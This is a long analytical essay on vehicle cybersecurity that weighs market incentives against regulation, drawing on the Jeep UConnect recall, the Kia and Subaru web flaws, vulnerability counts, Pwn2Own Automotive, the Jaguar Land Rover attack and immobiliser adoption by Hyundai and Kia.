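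The supplier began working on the problem immediately. In July 2014 the factories started building 2015 models with the port closed and a better firewall, and they made further changes in January and July 2015. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models got no fix until 16 July 2015, eighteen months after the test. The early improvements were incomplete, since the company recalled 2015 models built as late as July 2015.

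Fiat Chrysler may not have understood at first how serious the open port was. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, the researchers behind the Jeep demonstration, reported the weakness in stages, according to IOActive's *Remote Car Hacking* (2015). In October 2014 they told the company that a service inside the radio was exposed to outsiders. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram a chip in the radio and send any message to the car's internal network. They also said they would present their findings at two hacker conferences in August. They did not report until May that the attack worked over the cellular network as well as Wi-Fi.

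The repair therefore took eighteen months counting from the company's own test, or about two months counting from the news about the cellular network. Neither figure seems quite fair. Fiat Chrysler didn't know in January 2014 that someone could stop a Jeep from across the country, but it knew enough to change the cars it hadn't yet sold. It left the same port open in those it had.

The Jeep also had some protections that no security rule required. Miller and Valasek had made a Toyota Prius brake by flooding its network with false messages. When they tried this on the Jeep, its computer detected the conflicting messages and switched off automatic braking. They could bypass such checks by taking a genuine component offline, but that worked only at low speeds, as did their attack on the brakes. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely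 controlled* (2015) judged that the cars' safety systems reduced the danger but did not remove it, and warned of serious or fatal injury.

### What changed in July 2015

On 14 July a Fiat Chrysler committee approved free software updates for the affected vehicles, and letters and emails to tell the owners. The company informed NHTSA the next day and released the updates on 16 July. On 21 July *Wired* reported that Miller and Valasek had shut off a Jeep's transmission while the magazine's reporter was driving it on a highway near St. Louis, with a truck coming up behind. When Fortune (2015) asked how many owners had received the update, the company's spokesman declined to say.

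NHTSA asked for a safety recall on the day the article appeared. By 23 July the mobile carrier, Sprint, had blocked the port across its network, which stopped the known long-range attack without owners having to do anything. Fiat Chrysler had known for about two months that an attacker could use that network. It did not record when it first approached Sprint, so the work may have begun before the article appeared, but it was finished within two days of publication.

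Fiat Chrysler's committee met again on 23 July and decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under federal law, but that the company would carry out a recall anyway, "in cooperation with NHTSA". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened an investigation the next day, called the problem a "software security defect condition", and NHTSA (2015) used almost the same words in a letter to the company that September. Because Fiat Chrysler did what the agency wanted without accepting that the law required it, the next carmaker with such a flaw could still argue that it had no legal duty to recall its cars.

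Fiat Chrysler had other reasons to cooperate. Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* noted that the company was already in trouble with the Department of Transportation for mishandling 23 recalls of more than 11 million vehicles. NHTSA imposed a $105 million penalty on it in 2015 for such failures. A company with a cleaner record might have refused, or at least taken longer to agree.

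It is hard to say how much the recall itself added, because Fiat Chrysler had already released the software and decided to write to owners before NHTSA asked for anything. Under the recall, the company also mailed each owner a USB drive containing the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), and had to report its progress every quarter. The USB drives probably helped, because owners would otherwise have had to download the software themselves or visit a dealer.

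### How many cars did the repair reach?

The company had dealt with 38 percent of the roughly 1.4 million vehicles by October 2015 and 68 percent by January 2016, according to its figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The July 2016 report put the figure at 80 percent, so one car in five still had the old software about a year after the recall began. By July 2017 the total had reached 1,397,612 of 1,416,832, or 98.6 percent. NHTSA (2026) gives an average completion rate of 63.9 percent for vehicle recalls from 2015.

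The last part of that rise is a little odd. The figure jumped from 80 to 96 percent between the July and October 2016 reports, after gaining only about five points in the previous quarter. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016) shows a similar jump over the same period, from 82 to 96 percent, for a small companion recall. It is unlikely that so many owners in both recalls happened to install the update from their USB drives in the same quarter. Fiat Chrysler may have found a new way to deliver the update or changed how it counted repairs. A vehicle also counts as remedied if the company inspected it and found that it didn't need the repair. The final figure is still impressive, but it may not mean that 98.6 percent of owners installed the software.

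Judging by the percentages alone would greatly overstate the danger to the cars still waiting for a fix, because Sprint's block left attackers only one route, a short-range wireless attack from within about 30 metres. Fiat Chrysler estimated that only the 3 percent of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot were exposed to it.

The companion recall covered 7,810 Jeep Renegades with one of the same radios. Fiat Chrysler did not confirm that they were affected until 3 August 2015, eleven days after announcing the main recall (FCA US, 2015). By luck, Sprint's block had already protected them. Savage told Fortune (2016) that cars contained so much code from so many vendors that a maker could hardly know all of it. Such a firm cannot repair its cars quickly even if it wants to, because it must first find out which ones have the flaw.

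SC Media's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* reported that NHTSA closed its investigation on 5 January 2016 after finding that the radios Harman sold to other companies did not share the weakness. The agency's summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, covers 30 complaints from owners who suspected or alleged hacking. Owners filed 26 of them after the *Wired* article, and most concerned things like the radio or air conditioning. Three involved stalled engines and one sudden acceleration. The investigators did not confirm hacking in any of the complaints.

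That result supports the view that the flaw did little or no harm. The evidence would be stronger if hacking left obvious traces, but a driver whose engine cuts out will normally suspect a mechanical fault, and a police officer at a crash has little reason to examine the radio's software. However, Miller and Valasek needed months of skilled work to build their attack, and it is not obvious who else would have made that effort.

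### Kia and Subaru

More recent disclosures often involve the websites and servers that carmakers use to communicate with their vehicles. *Hacking Kia* describes how Curry and other researchers broke into a site for Kia dealers in June 2024. They registered as a dealer by sending the dealer site the sign-up request from the site for ordinary owners. They could then look up an owner's details, demote the owner's account and add themselves as the main user. An outside service converted a licence plate into the vehicle identification number they needed. The process took about 30 seconds and, on many newer models, let them locate, unlock and start the car without the owner being notified.

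Curry first had to ask Kia where to send a vulnerability report, and waited three days for an answer. He submitted the report on 11 June, followed up several times, and included screenshots of a working tool. On 14 August, 64 days after the report, Kia replied that it had fixed the flaw and was testing the repair. Curry published his findings in September, after checking that the repair worked. He said Kia had confirmed that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously. In 2023, he and his colleagues had already found vulnerabilities in Kia's systems for owners.

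Subaru fixed a flaw much faster, in about 16 hours. In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah found that the company's site for employees who managed its Starlink service let anyone who knew an employee's email address reset that employee's password. They got past the site's request for a second proof of identity by deleting the box that displayed it over the page. They could then unlock and start cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's past locations to within five metres. *Hacking Subaru*, which Curry published in January 2025, records that they reported the flaw just before midnight on 20 November and that Subaru had fixed it by four the next afternoon.

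The commands Curry lists for the two companies do not include braking or steering. These flaws would have been very useful to a thief or a stalker, but they were less likely to cause a crash than the ones in the Impala and the Jeep.

### Did repairs become faster?

The table shows how long each repair took. The Jeep has three rows because Fiat Chrysler dealt with new cars, old cars and the cellular network separately.

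| Flaw | Company learned of it | Repair | Time taken | Where the repair took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM OnStar | Spring 2010 | Late 2014 to early 2015 | Nearly 5 years | Software in cars already sold |
| Jeep, new cars | January 2014 | July 2014 (first changes) | 6 months | Factory |
| Jeep, cars already sold | January 2014 | 16 July 2015 | 18 months | Software in each car |
| Jeep, cellular access | May 2015 | 23 July 2015 | About 2 months | Mobile network |
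| Kia dealer site | 11 June 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 64 days | Company's servers |
| Subaru employee site | 20 November 2024 | 21 November 2024 | 16 hours | Company's servers |

Repair times in the table fall from years to hours, mostly because the repairs were of different kinds. GM and Fiat Chrysler had to change software in customers' vehicles, while Kia and Subaru only had to change systems they controlled. The closest older equivalent to the Kia and Subaru repairs is Sprint's block in 2015, and Kia in 2024 took about as long as Fiat Chrysler and Sprint had taken then. Subaru's 16-hour repair was faster than both, but it is one case and the flaw may have been easy to fix.

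Four companies are also a small and unusual sample. Researchers like Curry tend to publish after a company has fixed the flaw, so fixed flaws are overrepresented in the public record. The table would not include cases where a company ignored a report for years or a researcher agreed to stay silent.

There is better evidence that carmakers became more able to repair cars remotely, which GM could not do in 2010. Techdirt reported in 2015 that GM had since learned to send updates over the air, although most updates still required a USB drive or a trip to the dealer. In NHTSA's figures for recalls of every kind, the number of vehicles whose repair used a remote update rose from about 2.0 million in 2021 to a peak of 6.8 million in 2024, when Tesla accounted for three-quarters of the total. It then fell to 4.4 million in 2025, about 15 percent of all vehicles recalled that year. Many of the others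 had mechanical faults that software could not fix.

Carmakers had commercial reasons to develop remote updates, which save them the cost of a dealer visit and let them add features after the sale. This supports the case for market incentives, though security was probably a side benefit. A fast update can fix one flaw in the radio, but it does not by itself stop an attacker who finds another flaw from reaching the brakes. After the Jeep case, the CERT Coordination Center advised that updates are necessary but insufficient, and that carmakers should also isolate critical controls from systems that connect to the outside.

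A clear way to report flaws may also have helped. Curry had to ask Kia where to write and then chase the company for updates, while he sent his Subaru report straight to a security team, which answered within eight hours. A formal disclosure programme gives researchers a contact address and someone whose job is to reply. But the companies differed in other ways too, so we can't isolate the effect of such a programme from two cases.

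The evidence that publicity mattered is stronger. Fiat Chrysler did not fix the older cars for more than a year, then released the update about three weeks before the conferences where Miller and Valasek planned to speak. The recall and Sprint's block came within two days of the *Wired* article. Savage (2016), in *Modern Automotive Vulnerabilities*, likewise wrote that differences in how researchers disclosed flaws helped drive the response from industry and government. GM is a partial exception because it finished its repair months before the Jeep story, but it took far longer than Fiat Chrysler.

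Publicity works partly through the market, because buyers and investors learn something they could not have found out themselves. On this account, market incentives depend on outsiders willing to spend months taking a car apart and then embarrass its maker. Neither customers nor carmakers arranged for Miller and Valasek to examine the Jeep. A company would face less of this pressure if outsiders were less curious about its products.

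The law's effect is harder to isolate, because NHTSA had the same recall power in 2010 and 2015 but used it only in 2015. By August 2015 carmakers knew that the agency was willing to treat hacking as a safety matter, which may have encouraged them to act before it asked. In 2025 NHTSA classed 789 of 891 vehicle recalls as "uninfluenced", meaning that the carmaker began them without pressure from the agency. The other 102 covered slightly more than half of the recalled vehicles, so the agency seems to matter most for the largest recalls. Carmakers have a legal duty to recall defective cars, so even the uninfluenced recalls are not examples of market incentives working alone.

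### What can recall counts show?

NHTSA dates the first vehicle recall for a cybersecurity problem to 2015. From then until the end of 2025, manufacturers began 9,821 vehicle recalls in the United States. The two Fiat Chrysler recalls were clearly for cybersecurity, and both dealt with the same flaw. The agency's annual statistics have no category for cybersecurity, so counting any others would mean going through thousands of filings and deciding which software faults an attacker could have used. The share is almost certainly small, since even 50 such recalls would be only about half of 1 percent of the total.

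A simple count also treats a recall of a hundred cars the same as a recall of a million. The two Fiat Chrysler recalls were 0.2 percent of vehicle recalls in 2015 but involved 2.9 percent of the recalled vehicles.

The recall count may be low partly because carmakers rarely sell cars with dangerous flaws, as a supporter of the strong version could argue. To reach the brakes from far away, an attacker must chain several weaknesses together, which takes a lot of expert time, and NHTSA found no confirmed case among the Jeep complaints. But the count left out one of the two best-documented cases of its period, because the GM flaw never led to a recall even though it affected millions of cars.

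Companies can also fix flaws without telling the public. Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch* (2019) criticized Tesla for never acknowledging that it used FreeRTOS, software in which researchers found major vulnerabilities in 2018, or saying whether it had patched them. Outsiders could not tell whether Tesla had sent a fix to every car within days or done nothing. Companies can also fix flaws in their servers, such as Kia's or Subaru's, without recalling any cars. Quiet repairs are good for drivers, but they make it harder to judge how well the industry is doing.

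The legal definition narrows the count further, because a recall requires a defect that affects safety. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2016, made a related distinction when it warned that the danger to drivers rises if an intruder can reach critical vehicle controls. A flaw that reveals where a person has driven for the past year, or lets a thief start the engine, might never meet the legal test. Jeep's maker did not consider even a flaw that could disable the brakes to be a defect, so carmakers have probably decided in private that many lesser flaws were not defects either. Other measures, such as catalogues of known vulnerabilities, include more of these flaws but have their own problems.

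Recall data are more useful for tracking a repair after a company has announced it. They show how many vehicles the repair covers, how many owners have received it and how long they waited. For recalls between 2021 and 2025, makers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79 percent of cases. This time is counted from when the maker files the recall, however long it has known about the problem. Fiat Chrysler had its remedy ready a week before it filed, and the five years GM took are not counted.

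## Do vulnerability counts and real attacks show that cars are insecure?

Many flaws that never lead to a recall appear in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue in which each entry describes a known flaw. The catalogue holds well over a thousand entries related to cars, which makes cars look very insecure. Confirmed attacks on cars are much rarer, and people who disagree about market incentives tend to disagree about why.

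### What does the catalogue of known flaws show?

Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, searched the catalogue for automotive flaws from 2018 to September 2024. They started with 172 keywords, including carmakers' names, and looked for them in each flaw's description. The search needed a lot of tuning because "Audi" also matches "audio" and "car" matches "card". They then read the results and removed false matches, such as a flaw that let attackers use a website as a "vehicle" for an attack.

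This left 1,663 entries, which they sorted by kind of software. The yearly figures below are sums of their counts for each kind, and together they come to three fewer than their total.

| Year | All entries | Chips and embedded systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 175 | 134 | 41 |
| 2019 | 363 | 334 | 29 |
| 2020 | 295 | 226 | 69 |
| 2021 | 297 | 209 | 88 |
| 2022 | 239 | 95 | 144 |
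| 2023 | 174 | 22 | 152 |
| 2024 (to September) | 117 | 1 | 116 |

The total has fallen since 2019, but only because there were fewer entries for chips. Basu and Staron traced the 2019 peak to a large number of reports about Qualcomm chips. Entries for everything else rose from 41 in 2018 to 152 in 2023, and 2024 was on course for a similar number.

The types of flaw changed too. In 2019 the most common were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. The attack on GM's OnStar computer exploited a memory error. Flaws typical of websites later became more common, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a search box and the website runs them. Basu and Staron counted 10 such flaws from 2018 to 2021 and 77 from 2022 to September 2024. Many of the newer flaws are in software outside the car, such as programs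 for charging, renting or selling it.

Most of the flaws were rated serious. The catalogue scores severity from 0 to 10, and the yearly average ranged from 7.19 in 2024 to 8.08 in 2019, all in the "high" band. But the score reflects how much an attacker could do to the affected software, not how likely an attack is or whether it would hurt anyone. A flaw that exposes a rental company's whole database can score as high as one in a car's own computers.

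### Why can't we just count flaws?

The number of flaws in the catalogue depends on three things:

recorded flaws = flaws that exist × share that somebody finds × share of those that somebody publishes

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a carmaker's products contain 200 flaws, researchers find 10 percent of them, and the company lets half of those become public. The catalogue gains 10 entries. The company then cuts the flaws to 150, invites more researchers, who find 20 percent, and publishes everything they report. The catalogue now gains 30 entries. The number of new entries has tripled although the cars are safer, and a secretive competitor with worse cars may have no entries.

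A falling count is also hard to interpret. It is unlikely that flaws in car chips almost vanished between 2019 and 2024. The search matched words in the descriptions, so it would also miss entries if Qualcomm stopped mentioning cars when it described flaws in its chips.

The catalogue also has gaps where carmakers are most exposed. Medam (2026) notes in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* that flaws in the web services behind carmakers' apps rarely receive entries. Curry's team unlocked Kias and Subarus through flaws in company websites, so a count like Basu and Staron's would probably miss most such flaws. Their figures are good evidence that the industry now has more kinds of software to protect, but they can't show whether it protects that software better or worse than before.

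### What can a hacking contest prove?

Contests avoid some of these problems, because the organisers choose the products and pay people to break into them. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, has held the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in Tokyo every January since 2024. Contestants have a limited time to take over a product, preferably with "zero-days", which are flaws its maker does not know about. The organisers report the results in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2024* (Childs, 2024), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026).

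| Contest | New flaws | Prize money | Prize money per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | about $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | about $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | about $13,800 |

The prize money paid per new flaw fell by about half in two years, but this does not necessarily mean that flaws are becoming easier to find. The list of targets changed from year to year, and only the first team to break a target earns the full prize, so the payout per flaw falls when more teams compete.

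Most of the targets at the Pwn2Own Automotive hacking contest are not cars. Home chargers accounted for most of the flaws found in 2024, according to VicOne's *Rev Up for Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, and chargers were popular targets again in the next two contests. Contestants also broke into entertainment and navigation units that Sony, Alpine and Kenwood sell as upgrades for older cars. In 2026 one team took over a public fast charger and installed the video game Doom on it.

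Tesla is the carmaker most involved. On the first day of the 2026 contest, a team from the French company Synacktiv won $35,000 for combining two flaws to take over a Tesla entertainment system through its USB port (Childs). Under the rules in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025), contestants attack the Tesla's computers on a bench. SecurityWeek reported an extra prize of $100,000 for sending arbitrary messages on the car's internal network. Taking over the entertainment system is roughly the first half of what Miller and Valasek did to the Jeep, and the size of the extra prize suggests that the organisers consider the second half, sending messages on the internal network, much harder.

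A successful attempt is better evidence than a catalogue entry, because a team had to make the attack work in front of judges. It proves that the product had at least one flaw a skilled team could use, but not how many more there are. The overlap between teams gives some indication of that number. If a product had thousands of flaws that were easy to find, two teams would rarely bring the same one. On the last day of the 2026 contest, seven of the 13 successful attempts included a flaw that another contestant had used or that was already known. Fixing the obvious flaws might therefore make these products considerably harder to attack. However, teams that use similar methods will also find similar flaws, so the overlap may make the number of flaws look smaller than it is.

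The contests also provide some evidence about market incentives. Tesla has worked with the organisers since 2019 and sponsors the event, although no law makes it pay strangers to attack its products. Supporters of markets would expect this from a company with a valuable brand. Alpine's record is less encouraging. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day One Results* (2025) reports that a contestant won $5,000 with a flaw that somebody had already used against Alpine's unit at the previous year's contest, so Alpine had not fixed it despite a public demonstration and a year's notice.

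### How often do criminals attack cars?

André Weimerskirch, an executive at the car-security company Block Harbor who has worked in the field for more than twenty years, reviewed its history in a 2026 talk, *The Trajectory of Automotive Cybersecurity and the Role of AI*. He said that confirmed incidents "remain largely constrained to vehicle theft and chip tuning". Chip tuning means altering the software that controls the engine, usually to get more power, and it is often done by the car's owner. Block Harbor makes money by protecting cars, so Weimerskirch has no obvious reason to play down the danger.

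As of late 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a criminal remotely taking over a moving car. The Jeep that lost power on the highway in 2015 was part of a demonstration that the driver had agreed to.

Medam's research also found no record establishing that anyone had maliciously used the flaws it reviewed. It covers 77 products, including vehicles, chargers, dashcams and trackers, mostly from records published between January 2024 and September 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stated in 18 of 25 advisories that it knew of no malicious use, and did not address the question in the other seven.

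One of Medam's older examples shows that this wasn't for lack of opportunity. The MiCODUS MV720 is a tracker that owners fit to their cars, and it can cut off the fuel supply remotely. Researchers found that it had a built-in master password, which would let an attacker send commands to other people's trackers. They began trying to reach the manufacturer in September 2021. CISA published a warning in July 2022, and the company had reportedly fixed its website and apps by September 2022. For about a year, anyone who discovered the password could have stopped strangers' cars, but there is no record that anyone did.

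Security companies publish much larger numbers. VicOne's *2026 Automotive Cybersecurity Report* (2026) counts 610 cases in 2025, of which 161 became "global incidents", and claims that nearly 40 percent of the attacks VicOne observed targeted systems inside the vehicle. VicOne sells protection to carmakers, so it benefits when they are worried. This is a reason to check what its numbers include, though it does not make them false.

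VicOne draws on reported incidents, flaws from Pwn2Own (which it helps to run), criminal forums and other public sources. It covers ransomware and data leaks at car companies as well as attacks on vehicles. A stolen customer list could therefore count as much as a hijacked car, though only the hijacking endangers a driver. Criminals may also lie about what they have stolen. VicOne's total of 610 cases is compatible with Weimerskirch's assessment, because most of them could be attacks on companies, thefts or unconfirmed claims.

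### Does so little harm mean that cars are secure enough?

Supporters of the strong version of the market claim can make a good case from this record. Millions of connected cars have been on the road for a decade or more, and researchers have published many ways to attack them, yet the known harm from remote attacks on moving cars is close to zero. If hardly anyone attacks a car's brakes, spending billions more to protect them might prevent very little harm. On this view, the long lists of flaws mostly reflect researchers' skill at finding them.

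Critics reply that attackers have had little reason to cause crashes. Crashing a stranger's car earns a criminal nothing and could lead to a murder investigation. Car theft and engine tuning for customers both pay well, and these are the two areas where Weimerskirch finds confirmed incidents. Attackers seem to succeed where there is money to be made. Attacks on brakes may therefore be absent more because criminals lack a motive than because brakes are well protected.

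The critics are probably right that the cause is a lack of motive, but that doesn't fully answer the argument. A lack of motive lowers the expected loss, and therefore the amount of protection worth buying. Most people have a front door that a burglar could kick in, and it would be odd to call them all negligent.

But attackers' motives can change much faster than cars, which may stay on the road for fifteen years. Security that was adequate against attackers in 2015 could be inadequate in the same car in 2030. Weimerskirch expects AI to make attacks cheaper and easier, so that more people can carry them out and more systems become worth attacking. He also thinks AI could help defenders find flaws and detect attacks sooner, but that they may have to deliver updates within hours instead of months.

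The scarcity of known attacks gives good reason to think that everyday remote hacking of cars is rare, but it can't rule out a substantial risk of a rare disaster in which one flaw is used against a whole fleet. If criminals often hacked individual cars, we would expect to have seen it by now, because there are so many cars. The evidence about fleet-wide attacks depends on the number of years observed rather than the number of cars. If such an attack had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in the eleven years since the Jeep demonstration would be 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31 percent. Even if the yearly risk were 24 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time.

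The years with few real attacks cannot be credited to market incentives alone, because carmakers also faced recalls in the United States and, later, security mandates in many other countries.

### What did the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost, and who paid?

In late August 2025, the most expensive known cyberattack on a carmaker hit the internal computer systems, not the cars, of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker. The company shut down its systems and stopped production worldwide from 1 September. Its factories began a limited restart about five weeks later, on 8 October. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) indicates that the company also had trouble paying suppliers and distributing spare parts.

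The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British organisation that grades the severity of cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It judged that more than 5,000 organisations had suffered losses and that this was probably the most damaging cyber event in the country's history. The Centre modelled the estimate in mid-October, before anyone knew when production would fully recover, and left out JLR's factories and suppliers abroad.

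Most of the cost came from lost production. The Centre estimated that each week of complete shutdown cost JLR's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, so five weeks cost £540 million. It also assumed that output would then recover at a constant rate until early January. If output started from near zero, this recovery period adds around £650 million, though the model allows for JLR making up some of the loss later.

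The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that JLR itself would bear more than half of the £1.9 billion. InternetUA's later *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, puts the company's loss much lower, at about $350 million, or 14 percent of a national total of $2.5 billion. The two estimates probably differ in what they count, such as whether they include lost profit.

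If JLR bore more than half of the losses, it already had a strong incentive to protect itself, and the attack is better evidence that strong incentives sometimes fail than that they were missing. If it bore 14 percent, the attack looks more like a standard externality, where most of the harm falls on others.

Either way, suppliers lost a great deal through no fault of their own. JLR buys directly from nearly a thousand companies, and thousands more supply those companies. When orders stopped, some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a loan backed by somebody's personal assets. A small parts maker cannot inspect its largest customer's computer security and would struggle to charge more for the risk.

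Insurance could have covered some of the damage and given an insurer a reason to check JLR's security beforehand, but it is unclear how much of its loss, if any, JLR could recover. Its suppliers were in a harder position, because a policy that covers attacks on a firm's own computers may pay nothing when a customer's computers fail.

The British state also took on part of the risk. JLR asked UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, to guarantee a bank loan of up to £1.5 billion for up to five years. The agency's chief executive considered the risk acceptable and the fee sufficient, but the amount was too large for the agency's normal rules, so he needed a written instruction from a minister to go ahead (UK Export Finance (2025)). The business secretary, Kyle (2025), gave it the next day in *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)*. Parliament normally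 has 14 sitting days to consider such a commitment, but the government considered this case too urgent to wait, according to McDonald (2025) in *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability*.

JLR pays for the £1.5 billion guarantee, and taxpayers lose money only if the company fails to repay the loan. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production* reported that this was the first known case of the British government giving a private company financial help because of a cyberattack. Members of Parliament questioned why the help went to JLR and not directly to the smaller suppliers. Kyle replied that supporting JLR was faster, and that JLR would decide when to draw on the loan.

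Rescuing the company may have been sensible, since many of its suppliers could otherwise have gone bankrupt. But the rescue also weakens market incentives, because a large manufacturer that expects the state to help after an attack has less to lose from one. A small manufacturer can't expect the same help.

Investigators now suspect Russian hackers of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, though a loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). InternetUA's summary adds that the attackers got in through flaws in outdated software, stayed hidden for months, and never demanded a ransom. УНН's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover* (2026) reported that investigators were still trying to establish whether the Russian government had directed or tolerated the attack, and that the British government had not officially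 blamed anyone by late October 2026. If the suspicion is correct, somebody spent months preparing to damage a carmaker without trying to make money from it. Such an attacker might also be interested in disabling cars, even if it brought little profit.

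## Did car makers fit anti-theft devices without being forced to?

Market incentives have a good chance of working against car theft. Thieves attack cars every day, so a carmaker does not have to guess whether anyone will exploit a weakness. The victim is usually a customer, who can buy a different make next time. US federal law has never required immobilisers, the main defence against theft, so the American record shows what carmakers did without a domestic mandate.

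An immobiliser stops an engine from starting unless the right coded key is present. The key contains a small chip with no battery. When the driver turns the key, a coil around the ignition lock powers the chip by radio, and the chip sends a code to the car's computer, which lets the engine run only if the code matches one in its memory. In better versions, the computer sends a random number and the chip replies with a result calculated from that number and a secret, so a thief who records one reply cannot reuse it. Most immobilisers are "passive", meaning they switch on without the driver doing anything.

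Carmakers in the American market adopted immobilisers quickly. The devices were standard on 9 percent of vehicle series in model year 1990, 62 percent in 2000 and 97 percent in 2021, according to *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyses insurance claims. A series is roughly one model in one body style, such as the four-door Elantra, so a rare sports car counts as much as a best-seller.

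Hyundai and its sister company Kia were far behind other makers in fitting immobilisers. In model year 2011, immobilisers were standard on 17 percent of their series, compared with 92 percent for all other makers, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). By 2015, the figures were 26 percent and 96 percent. The two companies then caught up, reaching 84 percent in 2022 and every model in 2023.

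Most of the Hyundai and Kia models without a standard immobiliser offered one as an option. According to IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022), Kia said that most of its American cars had push-button ignition, which made them harder to steal. Buyers of the cheaper versions with an ordinary metal key often went without an immobiliser. They could in principle have paid for more security, but few car buyers know what an immobiliser is, let alone that nearly every rival includes one.

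### How much of this was the market?

Laws abroad may have raised the American figures. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998, and Canada from September 2007. A company that sells the same model in many countries may find it cheaper to use the same electronics everywhere.

The Canadian rule came too late to explain the 62 percent in 2000. The European rule came early enough to explain part of it, but some American makers had already started. General Motors had added immobilising devices to several models by 1994, and Ford later added them to its pickups, which sold mainly in North America. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that theft losses fell in both cases.

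American law also gave car makers a small incentive to fit anti-theft devices as standard rather than sell them as options. Since the 1980s it has required makers of models that attract thieves to mark the main parts with an identification number, so that police can trace them. A maker can get an exemption for a model if it fits an effective anti-theft device as standard. Congress capped the cost of marking at $15 a car, so the exemption cannot have saved makers much money.

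Insurers' data probably mattered more. The institute published theft losses for individual models, which insurers could use to set premiums and journalists to name the worst cars. Buyers could rely on these comparisons without understanding the electronics. When thefts of a model fell after it got an immobiliser, its maker had evidence to show insurers and customers.

These causes are hard to separate. Market incentives, with some help from the exemption, probably explain much of the rise up to 2000, while foreign rules may explain more of what followed. Still, most carmakers fitted a useful security device to nearly all their American cars when American law did not require it, which is some of the best evidence for market incentives in the history of car security.

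But the two laggards, Hyundai and Kia, fitted immobilisers as standard in Canada to the same models they sold without them in the United States, according to a court ruling reported in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026). The companies therefore already had a working design for these cars but left it out in the United States, which did not require it. The limited version of the market claim would predict this, because it holds that incentives were enough for most firms and a mandate reached the rest.

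### Why did the gap cost Hyundai and Kia so little?

For years, American thieves did not target Hyundais and Kias much more than other cars. In 2019, theft claims for the two makes' 2015 to 2019 models were almost identical to those for other makes of the same age, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. Insurers therefore had little reason to charge more for these cars, and the published loss data, which had helped General Motors in the 1990s, did not make Hyundai or Kia look bad.

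The expected loss from leaving out an anti-theft device includes the chance that thieves will learn about the weakness later. A supporter of markets could say that the companies were right to save the money because leaving out the device was doing little harm, but that argument omits this later risk. Insurance data measure past thefts, so they are a poor guide to a flaw that thieves have rarely used. By the time the data changed, millions of cars with the same weakness were on the road.

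Thefts rose when videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media. In the first half of 2021, theft claims for the 2015 to 2019 models were about twice as high as in the same months of 2019. They were 33 times as high in Wisconsin, where the trend caught on early, and nearly 16 times as high in Colorado. In the other states combined, they had risen by only 35 percent, so there was still time to protect most owners before thieves in their states learned the method.

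The thefts then spread across the country. In the second half of 2023, theft claims were more than eight times as common for Hyundais and Kias as for other brands (IIHS). Thieves in Minneapolis and Saint Paul stole 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025).

Many of the thieves were teenagers who wanted to joyride and get attention. An investigator told IIHS that they seemed to abandon most of the cars, which were too damaged to resell easily. Once the method was easy and widely known, a large wave of thefts began with little money at stake. This somewhat weakens the explanation that nobody hacks the brakes of moving cars because criminals can't make money from it.

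The thefts also harmed people other than the cars' owners. In Minneapolis, the attorney general's office linked thefts of Hyundais and Kias in 2022 to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 crashes. Some of those crimes would presumably have happened with a different stolen car. NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft* counted at least 14 crashes and eight deaths nationally by February 2023. SRS, a vehicle-safety consultancy, called that an undercount because news outlets had already reported 42 crashes. A pedestrian hit by a stolen Kia had no part in the decision to buy a car without an immobiliser, so these losses are an externality.

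### How quickly did the companies respond?

Hyundai and Kia started with new cars, as Fiat Chrysler had. Hyundai fitted immobilisers to every car it built after 1 November 2021, and Kia extended them to all its 2022 models, some partway through the model year. The companies had been moving towards this since 2015, so the thefts may only have sped up the change.

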